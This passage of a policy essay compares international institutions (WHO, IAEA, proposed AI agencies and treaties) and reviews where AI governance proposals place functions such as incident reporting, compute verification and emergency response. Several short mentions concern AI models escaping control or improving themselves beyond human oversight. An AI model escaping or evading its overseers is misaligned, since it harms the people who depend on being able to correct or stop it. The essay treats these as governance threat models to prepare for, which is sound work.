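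The flow of virus samples also slowed, because the WHO pays to ship them. According to NPR's *Why it's a bit surprising that the U.S. is attending* (2026), shipments had resumed by February 2026, and the CDC joined the next meeting on vaccine strains by video although the United States was no longer a WHO member. Dan Jernigan, a former senior CDC official, told NPR that things were not back to normal and that the United States might now have less say over the choice of strains. The network kept going largely because its laboratories belong to governments, which still want an effective vaccine.

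Functions that depended on the WHO's own money did worse. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports a $553 million funding gap for emergency operations in May 2026. A contingency fund that pays for the start of outbreak responses held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million. By March, 2,507 staff had left. The WHO Regional Office for Africa lost 13 per cent of its base budget, so its country offices could give health ministries less technical help.

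Nobody has fully replaced the American money. China now pays the most in mandatory dues, but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025 (The Star, *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?*, 2026). Germany also planned cuts to global health funding (Sassmannshausen, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*, 2026). The WHO has shrunk but has not collapsed. In September 2026 its Director-General denied that it was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts (RIA Novosti, *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет*, 2026).

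### The IAEA loses sight of Iran's uranium

Until June 2025 the IAEA had a fairly exact account of Iran's declared uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, nearly all of which inspectors had verified. With 25 kg of uranium-235 to a significant quantity, that is more than ten of them:

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

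Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. They were back at many of the undamaged sites by November, according to an IAEA statement (2025), but had to stop inspecting again when Israel and the United States attacked in February 2026. Since then they have inspected only the power plant at Bushehr.

The IAEA no longer knows how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. It also doesn't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared this plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Since February 2021, inspectors have also had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges.

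The IAEA may never recover some of what it lost, because its accounts depend on an unbroken record. If Iran now showed inspectors 400 kg of enriched uranium, they would have to judge whether the other 41 kg, about one significant quantity (roughly enough for a bomb), lay under rubble or in a hidden store.

No other body could do the IAEA's job in Iran. In commercial satellite images, the agency saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but it couldn't see what the vehicles carried. Governments can use spies, and the United States has offered up to $20 million for information, but other governments may not believe what the United States says it has learned.

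A regional inspectorate that Iran trusted more might have kept some access, but Iran's stated objection would apply to almost any inspector. Iran says monitoring cannot proceed while the US president threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argues that holding Iran responsible is blaming the victim. The IAEA says Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

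The IAEA's board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, when it voted 23 to 3 to do so (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The delay of almost 15 months was mostly a choice. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains that the board deferred the report several times to give Iran a chance to cooperate. Reporting sooner would probably have achieved little, because Russia and China both voted against the resolution and either can veto action by the Council.

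On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA has suggested gradual steps and says it could resume inspections at short notice.

### Did drug companies capture the WHO in 2009?

On 11 June 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu. The declaration triggered contracts that several governments had signed to buy vaccine. The disease turned out milder than many had feared, and critics suspected that vaccine makers had influenced the WHO's decision. Cihon and colleagues cite the episode as a case of "undue corporate influence".

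The reviews do not really support such a strong claim. In June 2010 the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that manufacturers had paid some of the scientists who helped write earlier WHO guidance on pandemic drugs, and that the WHO had not disclosed this. The same month, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly criticised the WHO's secrecy and complained of wasted public money. A review committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing and that critics had produced no direct evidence of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions. But it faulted the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret during the pandemic and for handling conflicts of interest poorly.

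The WHO had convened that committee itself, so the committee's verdict is not conclusive. Still, the evidence for poor disclosure is much stronger than the evidence for capture. National governments also decided for themselves how much vaccine to buy. France ordered 94 million doses and used only a small fraction, while Poland bought none.

Donors' influence on the WHO is easier to document. Leclerc reports that voluntary contributions make up about 60 per cent of its funding and that donors tie more than 85 per cent of these to particular programmes. Donors therefore decide how roughly half of the WHO's funding is used (0.6 × 0.85 = 51 per cent). This is legal and open, but it can lead the WHO to put donors' priorities ahead of its members' most pressing needs.

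### Are many bodies harder to capture?

A single authority gives lobbyists one place to concentrate their efforts. But Cihon and colleagues point out that having many parallel bodies favors powerful actors, who have the resources to attend them all.

Suppose there are six international bodies, and following each one properly costs $300,000 a year. A frontier developer can easily afford the $1.8 million to follow all six, but a campaign group with $600,000 can follow only two, so it cannot answer the developer's arguments at the other four. If there is only one body, both can attend, although the developer can still bring far more staff.

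Whether dividing authority protects against capture also depends on what the lobbyist wants. As with safety evaluators, it protects against bad approvals if a company needs every body's consent. But the same requirement makes it easier for a company to block a common rule, because it has to win over only one body. In either case, it would help to publish who pays the experts and to cover the travel costs of poorer participants.

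### Can better design prevent these failures?

Defenders of central bodies reply that brittleness comes from poor design. Cihon and colleagues largely agree, and list several remedies. One is a sunset clause, under which rules lapse unless members renew them. Such a clause gets rid of a useless body, but it also helps anyone who wants to end a useful one. Russia used its vetoes this way in the Syrian case, and New START expired. A better version might let the rules expire while the staff, records and inspections continue, or let a majority renew the mandate.

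A central body could also start with one function and add others once that one works. This limits the damage from an early mistake, but it can be very slow. The world trade system took 48 years to get from its first agreement to the WTO, and AI companies are unlikely to wait that long.

More reliable funding would help too. The WHO's members plan to raise mandatory dues to half of the base budget by 2030–31. But the United States paid 22 per cent of the dues, so even at that level, the departure of a member with the same share would remove 11 per cent of the base budget. Members also don't always pay. Sassmannshausen reports that the WHO collects only about 70 per cent of mandatory dues, and that members still owed over $184 million for 2025. A cap on each member's share and a full reserve fund would offer more protection. Small bodies with one funder need the same protection, as the scare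 over the CVE list showed.

Backup institutions work best when they can copy what the main institution holds, such as virus samples or a list of software flaws. They work less well for inspections, because a copy of the IAEA's records would not give another body's inspectors access to Iran's nuclear facilities at Isfahan.

### Failures of concentration and failures of consent

Cihon and colleagues concede that the real problem may be geopolitical rather than structural. One way to tell is to ask whether the same thing would have happened if several bodies had shared the work.

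The United States would probably have cut its spending on global health under any arrangement. But because so many functions drew on the WHO's budget, African health ministries also lost some technical help when the United States fell out with the organisation. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, worried that the WHO was cutting across the board instead of deciding which functions mattered most. Separate budgets would have contained some of this damage and made it easier for the United States to leave one programme while staying in another, as it did informally with influenza.

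The main problem in Iran is that the state refuses inspections, which it could also do if there were several inspectorates. Concentration may have contributed a little, because an organisation that both inspects and judges a state may lose access when it passes judgement. On 20 November 2025 the IAEA's board adopted a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran, and the same day Iran ended a September agreement with the agency on how to resume inspections. Giving the two jobs to separate organisations would help only somewhat, because Iran would still know where the inspectors' findings were going.

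If the United States or China refused to limit AI training, neither a world agency nor a dozen smaller bodies could make it comply. For functions that need less consent, such as sharing test methods or incident records, a central body can prepare for a country's refusal to join by letting non-members contribute and use the results.

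## Where do current proposals place each function?

People often model their proposals for new AI institutions on existing organisations. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) counted 49 proposals for new bodies and sorted them into seven models. They warn that people who base proposals on organisations from decades ago may underestimate how much the world has changed. States now tend to extend old rules or adapt old institutions instead of founding new ones.

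An analogy can also put a function in the wrong kind of body. In 2023, Geoff Mulgan and co-authors proposed a Global AI Observatory, which they compared with the IPCC. It would keep a standard global database of incidents and a register of crucial AI systems. But the IPCC reviews published research slowly, so it is a poor model for a body that has to handle reports of an escaped AI agent. Mulgan and co-authors argue for pooling the facts because governments need common evidence for their decisions. That reason supports keeping shared records whether or not the observatory resembles the IPCC.

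### From one agency to many

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for something like an IAEA for superintelligence, and António Guterres soon supported the idea. The founders wanted an authority that could inspect AI systems and restrict their deployment. The IAEA can inspect, but it cannot forbid a state to run a reactor, so they were proposing a body with more power than the IAEA has.

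The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that hopes for a single institution to govern AI quickly faded. It expects several institutions for each of four functions: scientific understanding, standards, sharing the benefits of AI, and collective security. It expects this because the functions differ, they suit different groups of countries, and states can start work without waiting for a treaty.

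The Carnegie Endowment considered how well existing international bodies would serve as models for AI governance. It liked the IPCC's neutrality on policy but thought AI needed faster reports, perhaps from separate panels on separate questions. It saw a good reason for common standards like ICAO's, because companies might otherwise move to countries with lax rules. But because AI, like electricity, affects every industry, Carnegie wanted existing agencies to write the rules for their own fields. It also suggested that countries report their AI laws to a clearing house, much as they report subsidies to the World Trade Organization.

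Its collective security category is less helpful because it covers both deterring attacks that use AI and preparing for existential risks. Together these include jobs as different as counting chips and directing an emergency response, which probably need different kinds of authority.

The Carnegie Endowment thought the team behind the International AI Safety Report would probably grow into a permanent scientific body, but the UN set up a separate panel and both now publish. It warned that if Western countries formed a club with its own standards, rival coalitions could do the same. That warning has held up better, since by the end of 2026 there was a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai and an American-led group around the San Francisco Declaration.

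Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, described the existing institutions as a "weak regime complex" whose members mostly worked in isolation. They proposed strengthening these institutions and coordinating them better. Their main reason was feasibility, since states saw AI as a source of competitive advantage and many international institutions already worked badly. They also thought separate institutions could adapt more easily to a fast-changing technology.

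That is a decent argument against waiting for a world agency, but the existing institutions needed to improve a lot. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO to implement its policy tools. They also doubted that industry-led bodies would write strict rules, because companies have the least to gain from them. In July 2024, the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 29 members that had achieved little by itself, merged with the OECD, a step Roberts and colleagues might have welcomed.

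*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body, published in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a small office in the UN Secretariat and help for poorer countries. The advisory body did not recommend an agency with powers to verify and enforce, but it thought states might need one if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in 2025, and the UN now has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but none of these can inspect a data centre or order a developer to stop.

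The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) justifies its UN-centred framework mainly by arguing that AI risks cross borders, so no country can manage them alone. The risks do cross borders, but that is equally a reason for a treaty among a few states or for shared records outside the UN. The OECD, which is not a UN body, already keeps such records. Its monitor is the source of the paper's incident figures, which rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024.

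### Certificates for countries, chips for members

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would pass if its rules and regulators met common standards. Members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

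The proposal combines ICAO's audits of states with the methods of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with poor controls. It is an informal body, but the Carnegie Endowment points out that its lists have real force because banks do less business with blacklisted countries.

Suppose lax AI rules bring a country $2 billion a year, and 30 per cent of its $10 billion in exports depend on AI. If every buyer enforces the import ban, the country loses $3 billion and would do better to tighten its rules. If only half of the buyers enforce it, the loss falls to $1.5 billion and the country gains more by keeping its rules lax. The certifying body therefore needs little power of its own, but it needs large importers to act on its findings. This is a good reason for a single list, since rival lists would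 let a country look for buyers who accepted the easier one.

For loss of control, the chip ban matters more than the import ban, because an import ban cannot keep out an escaped model. No government has founded such an organisation. A year later, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) were more cautious. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which of non-proliferation, verification or an international monopoly was most feasible, and looked for steps worth taking in all three cases.

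Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, set out four institutions that would fit together:

1. National regulators would require notice of large training runs, and later perhaps approve them in advance. They would audit data centres and could hold back a model that failed independent tests.
2. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. It could grow out of the Network of government institutes.
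3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.
4. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

Belfield argues that nuclear institutions are a suitable model because frontier training takes place at huge, visible sites and the supply of chips is even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This is a strong reason to track chips and use access to them as a reward, but a weaker reason for one agency to do the inspecting. Belfield would leave much of the inspecting to national auditors.

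Belfield says the argument would be much weaker if algorithms improved a lot or if developers could spread training over many sites. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, was possible by 2030. The largest runs may still reach that size, but algorithms have improved so much that a scheme built around enormous data centres could miss a growing share of capable models.

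The United States has since dropped its reporting rules for large training runs. Its chip controls also lack the incentive in Belfield's agreement, which would let a country earn chips by regulating AI safely.

### Treaties to limit or pause training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. People could keep using current, safe AI. The proposal relies heavily on verification because the parties do not trust each other. Such distrust is a good reason to have inspectors, but New START showed that they do not have to belong to a central inspectorate.

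Experts disagree about whether the United States and China could accept such a deal. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Wilkinson and colleagues think enforceable agreements are politically impossible for now. In their view, China cannot let outsiders see confidential model weights and training processes, and the United States has no incentive to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Limiting inspectors to counting operations might address the Chinese objection, but it would not address the American one.

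*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and adds a treaty of its own. Above a compute threshold, developers would face audits of their models, security and management. According to a forum post about the paper, *new ai safety treaty paper out*, a network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

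Giving the network the power to order a pause is sensible because its members understand the tests, but it would need a voting rule. Letting any one institute order a pause would risk false alarms. If all the institutes had to agree, the developer's home government could protect the developer by telling its own institute to vote no. The members would also have to agree on who joins, because the treaty is meant to include China, which was not a founding member of the present Network.

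### Preparing for a crisis

In a March 2026 paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis might end the deadlock, because it forces governments to decide quickly and makes it harder for any of them to block an agreement. They don't expect better summits to end it. They compare three earlier crises.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to four conditions: the harm fell on all the major powers, suitable institutions already existed, people largely agreed on what had gone wrong, and authority was concentrated. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, led to reforms in Britain but few internationally, since no international institution had jurisdiction or a plan. COVID-19 did far more damage than WannaCry,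 but governments argued about its origin, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. Three cases cannot prove much, but COVID-19 shows that a huge disaster is not enough to bring about international reform.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare agreements now. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons. American-led negotiators had a full draft years before other governments were ready to adopt it. For AI, governments would first settle the scope, main duties and technical terms, and leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until later. They want the text divided into modules, so that after a crisis negotiators could use the relevant part, such as the one on biological weapons or the one on autonomous weapons. They also want existing bodies to carry out as much of the agreement as possible.

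Some preparations do not need a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to cover financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write a procedure for cross-border incidents.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want to concentrate authority, and they cite the WannaCry attack, when Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre could coordinate the response because others trusted its technical knowledge. They would give AI safety institutes a formal role in crises. National emergency powers would take effect under conditions set beforehand, subject to the courts and democratic control. Rapid-response teams would work across borders from within the Network, because its members already test models together and have agreements with developers. This would work best among allies, since a Network team could not enter a Chinese data centre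 without China's permission.

The incidents of summer 2026 were a small test of the argument. The meetings and agreements that followed did not limit what developers may build. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that the harm was too small and too unevenly spread to meet their conditions, but then governments may need a much worse incident before they agree to such limits.

### The placements compared

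| Function | Proposal | Who would hold it | Reason, and any borrowed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting incidents | Mulgan and co-authors | A global observatory | Governments need common facts; model from the IPCC |
| Collecting incidents | Wilkinson and colleagues | National authorities, through trusted channels with companies | Companies hold most of the information |
| Setting tests and standards | Carnegie Endowment | Existing bodies, each for its own field | AI affects every industry |
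| Setting tests and standards | World Internet Conference | A system centred on the UN | AI risks cross borders |
| Verifying compute | Belfield | National auditors, with an international agency monitoring their governments | Training sites are large and chip makers few; model from the IAEA |
| Verifying compute | Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the United States and China | The parties do not trust each other |
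| Declaring emergencies | Wilkinson and colleagues | National governments, under conditions set beforehand | A fast response limits the harm |
| Enforcing limits | Trager and co-authors | Importing countries, on the strength of an international certificate | Uncertified countries would lose trade; models from ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force |
| Enforcing limits | Belfield | Countries that export chips | Developers cannot train frontier models without them; model from the NPT |
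| Enforcing limits | Scholefield and colleagues | A network of AI safety institutes | The institutes would oversee the audits |

Trager et al. and Belfield leave enforcement to countries that can withhold something, such as market access or chips. The international body only tells them whom to withhold it from. If emergency powers were only national, nobody would set the timing of a joint shutdown.

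### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
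- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered to share the institute's expertise with other countries and to have it help AI companies with independent evaluations.

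The G20 has an advantage over the Paris Declaration because the United States and China are both members. It has no permanent staff and its declarations are not binding, but its leaders can create a body with staff, as they did when they founded the Financial Stability Board at their 2009 London summit.

G20 members also tend to agree on words that they understand differently. Roberts and colleagues note that all members support fairness in AI, yet the EU was moving to ban facial recognition systems while China allowed systems that recognise people's ethnicity. Governments could likewise agree on the first guardrail but interpret it differently, since they want different things from AI.

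Nobody is yet responsible for most of the functions. The announcement calls for developers to report incidents quickly but does not specify a recipient or a deadline. Britain's domestic Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, by contrast, would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement does not mention verifying compute. "Step in" might cover an emergency, but nobody has the job of declaring one or directing the response. Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human control, but the guardrails set neither a point at which a developer must stop nor a penalty for continuing.

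Governments have time to fill these gaps before they sign anything, and the modular drafts that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend would be a sensible way to start. Testing is the function closest to being assigned, since the AI Security Institute will draft the standards and has offered to evaluate models. But the Compact would also need other qualified testers in case the institute has to suspend testing again.
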